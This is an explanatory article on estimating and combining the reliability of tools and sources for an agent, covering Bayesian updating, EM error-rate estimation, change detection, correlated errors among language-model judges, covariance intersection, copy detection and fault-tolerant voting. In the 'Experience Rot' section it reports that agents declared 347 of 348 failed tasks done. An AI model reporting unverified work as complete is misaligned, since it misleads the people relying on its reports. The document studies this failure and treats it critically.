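The probability of an outage never reaches 0.32, however often the tool repeats its report. Repetition quickly rules out a run of false alarms from a working tool, because the weight of that combination shrinks tenfold with each call. But the combination of a working server and a stuck tool keeps its weight of 0.095, while the two outage combinations start with a total weight of 0.05 that cannot grow. Even if the tool never missed an outage, the probability would therefore be at most 0.05/0.145, or about 0.34.

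After the third call, the probability of an outage starts to fall. A working tool misses 5% of outages, so it would probably have returned "up" at some point in a long run. The longer the run, the more likely the tool is stuck, and the probability of an outage moves back toward 0.05.

Now suppose the tool returns "down" three times and then "up". The "up" proves that the tool isn't stuck, so the three "down" outputs regain their full weight. The probability of an outage therefore rises from 0.31 to 0.71, even though an "up" on its own would be evidence against an outage.

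After just one "down", the agent can test the tool on a second server that it knows is working, which is more useful than any number of repeated calls about the first server. If the tool returns "up", it isn't stuck, and the probability of an outage on the first server rises from 0.21 to 0.33. If it returns "down" again, that probability falls to 0.08.

### Blaming the hypothesis or the evidence

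When an output contradicts what the agent expects, either one may be wrong. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how children handle this conflict. They modelled data from an earlier experiment in which 100 children aged 7 to 10 had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. In a video, the children were told to match keys to boxes by colour, but this worked only for the red box. The correct rule was to match the number on the key to the number of shapes on the box.

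The locks were also unreliable. Half the children sometimes failed to open a box with the correct key. For those children, the correct key worked 69% of the time on average, with the variation described by a beta distribution with *a* = 5.9 and *b* = 2.7. A child whose key fails can therefore attribute the failure to either the rule or the lock.

In the model, a key opens a box with probability *ρ* if the child's rule is correct about that pair, and never if it isn't. *ρ* is the child's estimate of how reliable the keys are, and Qin and colleagues set it to the mean of a beta distribution. Suppose a child gives the colour rule a probability of 0.8 and *ρ* is 0.7. One failure lowers the probability to 0.55, and a second with the same key lowers it to 0.26. If *ρ* were 1, the first failure would lower it to zero. A success is much more decisive, because it refutes every rule under which the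 key should have failed.

Qin and colleagues compared four versions of the model by how well each matched the number of boxes a child had opened at each point. Lower scores indicate a better fit:

| Version of the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of rules, fully reliable keys | 327 |
| Fixed list of rules, unreliable keys | 109 |
| New rules allowed, fully reliable keys | 100 |
| New rules allowed, unreliable keys | 46 |

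The full model still fits best after a penalty for its extra parameters, but a count of opened boxes doesn't directly show what a child blamed for a failure. Better evidence is that children often immediately retried the same key in the same box, which makes sense only if they thought it might work the second time.

Language models can make similar judgements when a prompt mentions that keys may fail. In one run, GPT-5.2 worked out the number rule and tried the correct key in the pink box, but the lock didn't open. It kept the rule, used it to open the red box, and then opened the pink box with the key that had failed earlier. DeepSeek V3.2 never found the rule, even with perfectly reliable keys.

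The children's retries are reasonable if a lock sometimes sticks at random, but an agent shouldn't copy them with a tool that stays stuck.

An agent must also avoid counting the same output twice. If it strongly believes that the server is working, an "up" should raise its trust in the tool that returned it. But it shouldn't then use that higher trust to give the same "up" more weight. The four-way calculation above avoids this mistake because it uses the output once to update both beliefs together.

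### Learning error rates without the answers

Even if nobody ever finds out what the true state was, an agent can estimate how reliable several sources are from how they agree and disagree on the same cases. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for this to deal with errors in patient records. The same model works with diagnostic tests in place of people, according to the documentation for Stan, a language for statistical models.

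Consider three status tools, A, B and C, and 20 past incidents in which customers complained about the website. No record shows whether the server was really down.

| Outputs | Incidents |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 10 |
| A and B agree, C differs | 4 |
| A and C agree, B differs | 4 |
| B and C agree, A differs | 2 |

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that A returned "down" in half the incidents in each row. Each tool then has a single accuracy that applies to outages and false alarms alike. The method works as follows:

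1. Guess the state in each incident by majority vote.
2. Score each tool against the guesses. A agrees with 18 of 20, an accuracy of 0.90, and B and C each agree with 16, an accuracy of 0.80.
3. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability of each state in each incident. When B and C outvote A, the weight for A being right is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 and the weight for A being wrong is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, so A is right with probability 0.36.
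4. Score the tools again, using these probabilities in place of the guesses. A now gets 0.36 of a point for each of those two incidents, where it previously got nothing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

| Pass | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Probability that A is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
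| Final | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The method favors A's output over the majority's. B and C agree with each other in only 12 incidents, but each agrees with A in 14, which is the pattern we would expect from one good tool and two mediocre ones.

In general, let *π*ₖ be the overall frequency of state *k*, and let *C*⁽ʲ⁾ₖₗ be the probability that source *j* reports *l* when the state is *k*. If source *j* reports *l*ᵢⱼ on case *i*, step 3 calculates:

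$$p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,l_{ij}}$$

Step 4 sets *π*ₖ to the average of *p*ᵢ(*k*) over all cases, and re-estimates the error rates:

$$C^{(j)}_{k,l} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,l_{ij}=l} p_i(k)}{\sum_i p_i(k)}$$

Statisticians call this alternation the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm. Each pass makes the observed reports at least as probable as before. Dawid and Skene describe it as slow but sure, although the result can depend on the starting point. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of its solution is hard to characterise in general, but according to *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017), it converges to the true error rates from a suitable starting point.

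### What agreement cannot settle

A second explanation fits the 20 incidents equally well. Suppose A is right only 5% of the time, B and C are each right 28% of the time, and the server was in the opposite state in every incident. Every pattern of agreement then has the same probability as before, so no amount of further data of this kind would let an agent determine whether the sources are all mostly right or all mostly wrong.

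The method chose the first explanation because it began with a majority vote, which assumes that the tools are mostly right. Other versions make the same assumption in different ways. For example, the pseudocode in *SkillAggregation* (2024) draws every source's starting accuracy from between 0.5 and 1. The assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail when all the sources are out of date or misread the question in the same way. The best protection is to have a few known answers. If the agent knows that the server really was down in even one incident where all three tools returned "down", the first explanation becomes 123 times as probable as the second.

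Agreement between two sources is not enough to estimate how reliable each one is. If two tools agree in 70% of cases, one may be perfect and the other right 70% of the time, or both may be right 82% of the time. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to two language models that classify code comments. It starts from 400 human labels and uses priors that favour accurate classifiers. Without these, agreement between the two models couldn't show which was better.

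A more serious problem is that sources can look accurate because they make the same errors. The method assumes that, given the true state, each source's errors are independent of the others'. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are right 70% of the time and always return the same output because they read the same monitoring station. A then agrees with them in 66% of incidents. The method estimates that B and C are always right and that A is right 66% of the time, so it ranks A last even though A is the most accurate.

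Sources can share errors without copying each other. An outage that affects only some visitors may be hard for any tool to detect, so several tools may miss it. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds a measure of each item's difficulty to the model for this reason. This helps when shared errors come from harder items, but an agent that suspects copying needs to find out where the sources get their data.

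### Web sources and the programs that read them

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied the same idea to the web. The team, at Google, used 2.8 billion statements that 16 programs, called extractors, had pulled from more than two billion pages. Each statement has a subject, a property and a value, such as a person, "nationality" and a country. The method gives every page a starting accuracy of 0.8 and uses these accuracies to estimate the probability of each statement. It then sets each page's accuracy to the average probability of its statements, and repeats both steps.

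The main addition is a second hidden layer, which represents whether the page made the extracted statement. A false statement can come from the page itself or from an extractor that misread it. Dong and colleagues report that extraction errors are far more common, so a method that attributes every extracted statement to the page will underrate many reliable pages.

The paper illustrates this with Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages give it as the USA, two falsely give it as Kenya, and two don't mention it. Five extractors read these pages, and some misread them so often that counting extractions gives a tie, with 12 each for "USA" and "Kenya".

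The method first works out what each page contains. Every extractor has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, like the status tool. The worst one returns a value 17% of the time whether or not the value is on the page, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its output has no effect. The method then weighs the pages against each other. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page multiplies the weight of its answer by 15. Four pages give "USA" a weight of 15⁴ and two give "Kenya" a weight of 15², so "USA" has a probability of 0.995.

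When an agent reads a page through a summarising model, a false sentence in the summary can come from the page or from the model. If the agent attributes every false sentence to the page, it may stop using a good source while still relying on a bad summariser. Comparing several summaries of the same page, or the same summariser's output on several pages, helps the agent tell where the errors come from.

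Dong and colleagues manually checked 100 websites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Of the other 15, 12 mostly contained trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films are in Hindi, and none failed because of false facts. A source can therefore earn a high score on easy questions, which is weak evidence of how it will do on hard ones. The scores also differed greatly from popularity. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

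Few pages contain enough statements for a reliable score, and 74% of web addresses in this data provided fewer than five. The method can merge small sources with others from the same website, which halved the calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) when all sources started with a score of 0.8. Using known facts from Freebase, a public database, to set the starting scores cut the error to about a tenth of its original value without any merging. Freebase also provided many of the test answers, so this comparison may exaggerate the benefit. The method can't detect copying across billions of pages, so a false claim that many sites copy can raise the scores of all of them.

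### When reliability changes

All these methods assume that a source's error rates stay the same. If they change, a long record of correct outputs makes the estimate slow to adjust. Suppose a tool has been right 200 times in a row and then breaks and produces only wrong outputs. After ten of these, the beta distribution still puts its estimated accuracy at 0.95.

The simplest remedy is to discount old records. For example, the agent can multiply its counts of right and wrong outputs by 0.9 before it adds each new one. Its estimate after the same ten errors is then 0.37. However, the counts never add up to more than ten, so even a perfect tool can't score above 0.92. A factor closer to 1 gives more precise estimates but makes the agent slower to detect a change. Discounting has the same role as process noise in a Kalman filter.

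Alternatively, the agent can keep the full record and test for a change in the tool's reliability. Suppose a healthy tool is wrong 10% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time. A wrong output is then five times as likely from a faulty tool as from a healthy one, and a right output is 0.56 times as likely. The agent multiplies these ratios together as outcomes arrive, resets the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1, and concludes that the tool has changed when the product passes 100. Three errors in a row are enough, and so are four errors alternating with three right outputs. Engineers call this a CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, because they usually add logarithms instead of multiplying. Unlike the surprise test for a single reading, a CUSUM test can detect a change that shows only over several outputs. After an alarm, the agent should stop relying on the old record and start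 a new one.

Both remedies require checked outcomes. Without them, the agent can still track how often each output appears. The status tool should return "down" in about 14% of calls, so a week at 40% means something has changed, although the agent can't tell from this alone whether it is the server or the tool. Neither remedy helps in time against a source that reports accurately until a false report will do the most damage.

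Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested whether language-model agents notice when a tool that used to work stops working. The test is based on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Agents handled 90 scheduling requests with three groups of tools that all claimed to do the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and the others returned a failure message. The working group changed after request 15. After requests 40 and 65, each run split into three versions, in which the agent had to return to a group that had worked before, switch to one that hadn't, or keep using the same group.

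This table shows how many requests the agents completed between requests 40 and 65, averaged over 16 runs per model:

| Model | No change | Return to the first group | Switch to the new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

With three groups and clear failure messages, an agent that moved on after each failure would find the working group after at most two failed calls. GPT-5.5 did best mainly because it hedged: after the switch to a new group, it called all three groups in about half of its turns, and only a quarter of its calls went to the new group. This completes the task but makes many unnecessary calls, which would be risky if they had side effects.

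Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. The main score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 scored 0.86, up from 0.14, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.74, up from 0.38, but the other two models hardly improved. The first two models could evidently follow a sensible policy but didn't adopt it on their own. In this test, a working tool never fails and the others always do. Real tools fail occasionally even when nothing has changed, so the same instruction could make an agent abandon a good tool after one bad call.

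### When the record itself goes out of date

An agent's memory of how to use a tool is also a source, and it can become wrong while the tool still works. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested this with a simulated calendar, task list and mail client. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one calendar version stored participants in a field called "attendees" and the other in "guests". The services accepted requests in the old form and returned the usual success message, but ignored or misread the part that had changed.

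The experiment covered six models and 12,624 episodes. Agents attempted a task with no experience, with valid experience from a similar task on the same version, or with out-of-date experience from a similar task on the other version. When the documentation left out what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with out-of-date experience.

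On these figures, valid experience adds 37 percentage points and out-of-date experience subtracts 40. An agent that always trusts its experience would therefore do better than a novice as long as fewer than about half of its tools had changed since it last used them. The case for trusting experience is much weaker when documentation is complete, because agents without experience already succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, while those with out-of-date experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%.

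At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before their first change to the service, whether or not their experience was valid. Even when the tool's definition listed the new field, 69% of agents with out-of-date experience began with the old usage. Their success rate fell with more experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. A longer run of successes justifies more trust in a method if nothing has changed, but it shouldn't outweigh a definition that shows a change.

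Warnings in the form of a version number and an update notice raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when it appeared next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session. When the documentation lacked the answer, success was 25% even with the instruction next to the request.

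Telling agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch worked better. It raised success to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation, but more than doubled the number of model calls. In a set of 281 runs where agents used the old form first, 94 of the 97 that read back the result succeeded, compared with 1 of the 184 that didn't. The services and changes were artificial, and all six models ran in the same simple program, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

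Reading back works because it lets the agent check whether its request worked. The services returned the same success message whether or not the request had worked, and with complete documentation, agents reported 347 of 348 failed tasks as done. An agent that records each of those messages as a success will trust its outdated method more after every failure.

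## Combining several sources

Once an agent has estimated how reliable each of its tools is, it can combine their outputs. If the tools' errors are independent given the true state, the probability of a set of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. The agent can therefore multiply the likelihood ratios, or add their logarithms:

$$\log \frac{P(H \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)} = \log \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} + \sum_i \log \frac{P(E_i \mid H)}{P(E_i \mid \text{not } H)}$$

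Suppose the status tool returns "down", which raises the probability of an outage from 0.05 to 1/3. A second tool with the same error rates, running on a different network, also returns "down". This multiplies the odds of 1 to 2 by another 9.5, and the probability rises to 0.83. If the second tool returns "up" instead, the probability falls to 0.027, below the initial 0.05. An "up" from these tools is stronger evidence than a "down", but a majority vote would treat one of each as a tie.

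For numerical readings, the agent should weight each one by the inverse of its variance. Suppose one thermometer reads 10 degrees with a variance of 1, and another reads 12 with a variance of 4. If the first gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined estimate is:

$$w^2 \sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2 \sigma_2^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad w = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

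Here *w* is 0.8, so the estimate is 10.4 degrees with a variance of 0.8. A plain average would give 11 degrees with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the first thermometer alone. The Kalman filter's update is the same calculation, with the prediction in place of one thermometer's reading.

### When sources share errors

Two tools may get their outputs from the same source. If the second status tool reads the same cache as the first, it will always repeat the first tool's output, so the probability of an outage stays at 1/3.

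Partial copying falls between full copying and independent checks. Suppose the second tool copies the first tool's output half the time and runs its own check otherwise. After a first "down", it returns "down" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975 if there is an outage and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55 if there isn't. The second "down" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8.

| Second tool | Outage probability if it returns "down" | If it returns "up" |
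|---|---|---|
| Checks independently | 0.83 | 0.027 |
| Copies the first half the time | 0.47 | 0.027 |
| Reads the same cache | 0.33 | Cannot happen |

The second column of probabilities is the same for the first two tools because a disagreement proves that the second tool didn't copy this time, so its "up" gets full weight as evidence.

The kind of error the tools share also matters. If network congestion causes both tools to raise the same false alarms but they miss outages independently, two "down" outputs give a 0.32 probability of an outage, slightly less than a single "down" gives. If they miss the same outages but raise false alarms independently, two "down" outputs give 0.83, the same as if the tools were fully independent. An agent that gets two "down" outputs should therefore ask what could have caused both tools to raise a false alarm. If it gets two "up" outputs, it should ask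 what could have caused both to miss an outage.

For numerical readings, the usual measure of shared error is correlation. Suppose *n* readings each have variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. Their sum has *n* variance terms and *n*(*n* − 1) covariance terms of *ρσ*² each. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}$$

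More readings shrink only the last term, so the variance never falls below *ρσ*². We can express this as an effective number of independent readings:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten readings with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7 independent ones. A hundred are worth about 3.3, and adding more never raises the total above 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

An agent that wrongly assumes independence can do worse than if it had ignored the second source. If the two thermometers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate of 10.4 degrees has a true variance of 1.12, while the agent believes it is 0.8. The first thermometer alone has a variance of 1, and at this correlation the best weight for the second thermometer is zero.

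### Covariance intersection

Often nobody knows how correlated two sources are. Suppose a robot sends its position estimate to a second robot, which combines it with its own estimate and sends the result back. That result contains some of the first robot's own information. If the first robot treats it as new evidence, its confidence will grow with every exchange, even though neither robot has taken a new measurement.

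In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection for this problem. It represents each source's uncertainty as a covariance matrix, a table of the variances of several quantities and the covariances between them. For estimates *a* and *b* with matrices *A* and *B*, the combined estimate *c* and its matrix *C* are:

$$C^{-1} = \omega A^{-1} + (1-\omega) B^{-1} \qquad\qquad c = C\bigl(\omega A^{-1} a + (1-\omega) B^{-1} b\bigr)$$

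The agent chooses *ω* between 0 and 1 to make *C* as small as possible, for example by minimising the total variance. The formula resembles inverse-variance weighting, but the weights *ω* and 1 − *ω* add up to 1, so the method never counts the two sources as more than one source's worth of information. If neither source understates its own errors, the combined matrix won't understate the combined estimate's error, however the sources' errors are correlated.

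With a single quantity, the method keeps the better reading, which for the two thermometers is 10 degrees with a variance of 1. It is more useful when each source is accurate about something different. Suppose one robot estimates its own position with a variance of 1 north–south and 9 east–west, and another robot's estimate of the same position has these variances reversed. By symmetry *ω* is 1/2, and the combined variance is 1.8 in each direction. If the agent knew that the errors were independent, it could report a variance of 0.9 instead.

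The same idea works for odds. If the agent raises each tool's likelihood ratio to a power and the powers add up to 1, two "down" outputs have a combined ratio of 9.5 and the probability of an outage stays at 1/3. This is a cautious default for an agent that can't tell whether two tools share a cache, but it discards a lot of evidence if they don't.

### Finding out who copied

With enough past outputs, an agent can look for copying directly. In 2009, Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava developed a method for detecting copying between web sources. It treats shared mistakes as much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Two independent sources will often both be right, but they are less likely to make the same mistake because there are usually many possible wrong answers.

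Suppose two websites are each right 80% of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If one site copies the other, it does so for 80% of its answers. The likelihood ratios for copying are:

| What the two sites say | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
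| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

If the odds are 99 to 1 against one site copying another, two shared mistakes are enough to change them to about 16 to 1 in favour. To find out which site is the copier, the method compares each site's accuracy on the answers they share with its accuracy on the rest. A copier's shared answers reflect the original's accuracy, so they may be noticeably more or less accurate than the answers it writes itself. The agent can then give the copier less weight.

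The ratio of 40 holds only if wrong answers are spread out. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If two independent sources choose the same wrong answer that often, the likelihood ratio for a shared mistake falls from 40 to about 5. An agent should look for mistakes that two sources are unlikely to make independently, such as an odd misspelling or a mistyped date.

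### How often language models make the same mistake

When an agent asks three language models the same question, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

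Forecasts show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. These models are old, but newer ones don't seem to be more independent.

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of judges to check product labels for online shops. All three calculate the effective number of judges:

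| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Strictly, the effective number describes how precisely the judges' average error rate can be measured, and an agent can't always use it to interpret a particular vote. But it gives a good approximation in Kohli's data. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 91% of those. Each judge was right about 68% of the time. If we assume the three possible labels are equally common and errors are evenly split between the two wrong ones, two independent judges who agree would be right 90% of the time, and nine would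 be right well over 99.9% of the time.

Models may fail together because some questions are harder than others. Kohli tested this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, or 14% with finer groups. This doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause, because a question can be easy for people and hard for every model. Whatever the cause, a unanimous answer gives an agent only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

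Errors in the answer key are a more serious concern, since a wrong key makes every accurate judge appear to fail on the same item. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the reference labels barely affected the correlation among their open models. But those models were wrong on over a third of the items. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were wrong on only about 8%, so a few bad labels could account for a much larger share of these three models' apparent errors.

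An agent can't work out how often all its sources fail together from pairwise correlations alone, even accurate ones. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and any two of them are both wrong on 2%. All three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 2% of questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, makes this point and tests it on 67 models. On a set of mathematics problems, the models all failed together on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, some of which may have had grading errors, but its 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1% excludes the prediction.

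Asking the same model again provides even weaker evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 family models on difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. GPT-4.1 is no longer current, but the same problem applies to any model. Repeated sampling can reveal when a model is guessing, but the model will keep repeating errors it has learned with confidence.

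### Whether voting helps

On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Five of the 17 models came from the same family, and the errors they shared contributed to these wrong majorities.

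Part of the problem is that a majority vote gives weak and strong models the same weight. Weighting each model by its log likelihood ratio should help, but it can't create independent evidence. In Kohli's experiment, more sophisticated methods, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. But a panel can outperform every individual judge, as the one in *SynthAVE* did.

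Choosing more varied sources helps more than adding similar ones. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading commercial models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six commercial ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made many more errors, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

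An agent can also estimate how different two models are without knowing any correct answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much one model's writing helps a file-compression program compress another's. Across 38 models, the pairs with the least similar writing shared about half as many errors, after correcting for chance, as the pairs with the most similar writing. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. For a question about a server, an access log is probably a better second source than another language model, because the log doesn't depend on what models have learned.

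### Combining checks on a program

*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule for independent sources to code written by language models. The hidden state is whether a program is correct. A controller uses the share of first attempts that usually pass as its starting probability that the program is correct. It can then run three critics that take little compute: a syntax check, a set of public tests and a second language model that reads the code. The controller uses past programs with known results to estimate how often each critic passes correct and incorrect code, and multiplies the likelihood ratios to update that probability.

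The controller can also request a rewrite, which may fix a bug or introduce one. One version of the controller accounts for both possibilities in the predict step of a Bayes filter, using measured rates of fixes and new bugs. Finally, the controller can run the verifier, usually a full test suite, which determines whether the code is correct but may take a lot of time or compute.

The critics' weights vary greatly between tasks. The syntax check was almost worthless on many sets of problems, because current models nearly always write code that parses. The second language model was among the best critics on one set of bug-fixing problems, but on some other sets it approved incorrect programs slightly more often than correct ones. An agent that gave each critic one vote would miss these differences.

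The controller doesn't allow for errors that the critics share. Suppose a program has a 20% chance of being correct, and the public tests and the second model each pass 90% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones. If both pass the program and their errors are independent, the probability that it is correct rises to 69%. If they always make the same mistakes, for example because neither checks an empty input, the probability rises only to 43%. With a reward of 100 for a correct program and a penalty of 50 for verifying it, the controller would verify the program in the first case but not in the second.

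The paper's largest measured gains don't show that the controller combined the critics well. On SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the fixes, the controller scored 67.3 points more per task than a policy of verifying every fix. A correct fix earned 100 points, and each verification subtracted 90. Only about 21% of first attempts passed, so verifying everything would lose about 69 points per task. A controller that gave up immediately would score zero and show almost the same gain. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from skipping verification. On two sets of easier problems, the simpler version of the controller scored exactly the same as verifying everything.

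A separate test gives better evidence for the combined belief. Papamarkou and colleagues used the belief to rank another agent's programs by how likely they were to be correct, and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. The belief averaged 0.866 across two sets of problems. The next best method, which used the probability the model assigned to its code, averaged 0.801. Most of the advantage came from the harder set. On the easier set, a simple average of tool successes scored 0.842, slightly better than the belief's 0.820. The test covered only one agent with one model.

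### Outvoting faulty sources

The methods so far assume that errors follow known probabilities, but a broken sensor can return anything. If three thermometers read 21.4, 21.6 and 35 degrees, their average is 26. The median is 21.6, and would still be 21.6 if the faulty thermometer read 350.

In general, a trusted combiner needs 2*f* + 1 sources to tolerate *f* that are faulty in arbitrary ways. At least *f* + 1 of the sources are then correct, so a majority vote on a yes-or-no question always gives the right answer. For numerical readings, the median lies within the range of the correct ones. With only 2*f* sources, half could be faulty and report the same wrong value, and the combiner couldn't tell which half was correct.

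Keith Marzullo extended this approach to sensors that report an interval. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least *n* − *f* of their intervals. His method returns the span from the lowest to the highest point where at least that many intervals overlap. Suppose three thermometers give 20–22, 21–23 and 34–36 degrees, and at most one is faulty. Only the first two intervals overlap, so the temperature must be between 21 and 22 degrees. If no two intervals overlapped, the agent would know that more than one thermometer was faulty.

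A faulty sensor can still make the result less precise. If the third thermometer gives 19–30 degrees, its interval overlaps both others, and the combined range becomes 20–23. That range contains the true temperature but is wider than either correct interval.

More sources are needed when there is no trusted combiner and the sources have to agree by sending messages to each other. Suppose at most one of three monitoring agents, A, B and C, is faulty. A reports its observation to the other two. B receives "down" from A, but C tells B that A sent it "up". Either A sent two different reports or C is misreporting what A sent, and B can't tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. B has to accept "down" because A may be working properly. But if A did send two different reports, C has to accept "up" for the same reason, so B and C disagree even though both are working.

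Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that withstanding *f* faults in this way requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants. With a fourth agent, D, agents B, C and D can each compare what A told them directly with what the other two say they heard, and take the majority. If one of them lies about A's message, the others outvote it. If A is the liar, B, C and D all see the same three versions and reach the same conclusion. Digital signatures remove the need for 3*f* + 1 participants, because C can no longer invent a message from A.

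These limits hold only if no more than *f* sources fail, and shared causes make that assumption much riskier. Suppose each of three sensors fails independently on one flight in 1,000. Two or more will fail together on about three flights in a million. If a shared cause, such as ice, also disables two of them on one flight in 100,000, it adds ten double failures per million flights. Most double failures then come from the shared cause, and making each sensor more reliable on its own does little to prevent those.

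### Voting on aircraft

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Airliners measure it with small vanes on the fuselage.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two of these vanes, but its MCAS software, which pushed the nose down when the angle appeared too high, used only one on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, according to Indonesia's final accident report. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March, the left vane reached 74.5 degrees while the right one never exceeded 15.3, according to Ethiopia's preliminary report. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on both flights, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

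When two sensors disagree, an agent can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which. Boeing's revised software compares the two angle-of-attack vanes and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This works because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A function that must keep running needs a third sensor to identify the faulty one.

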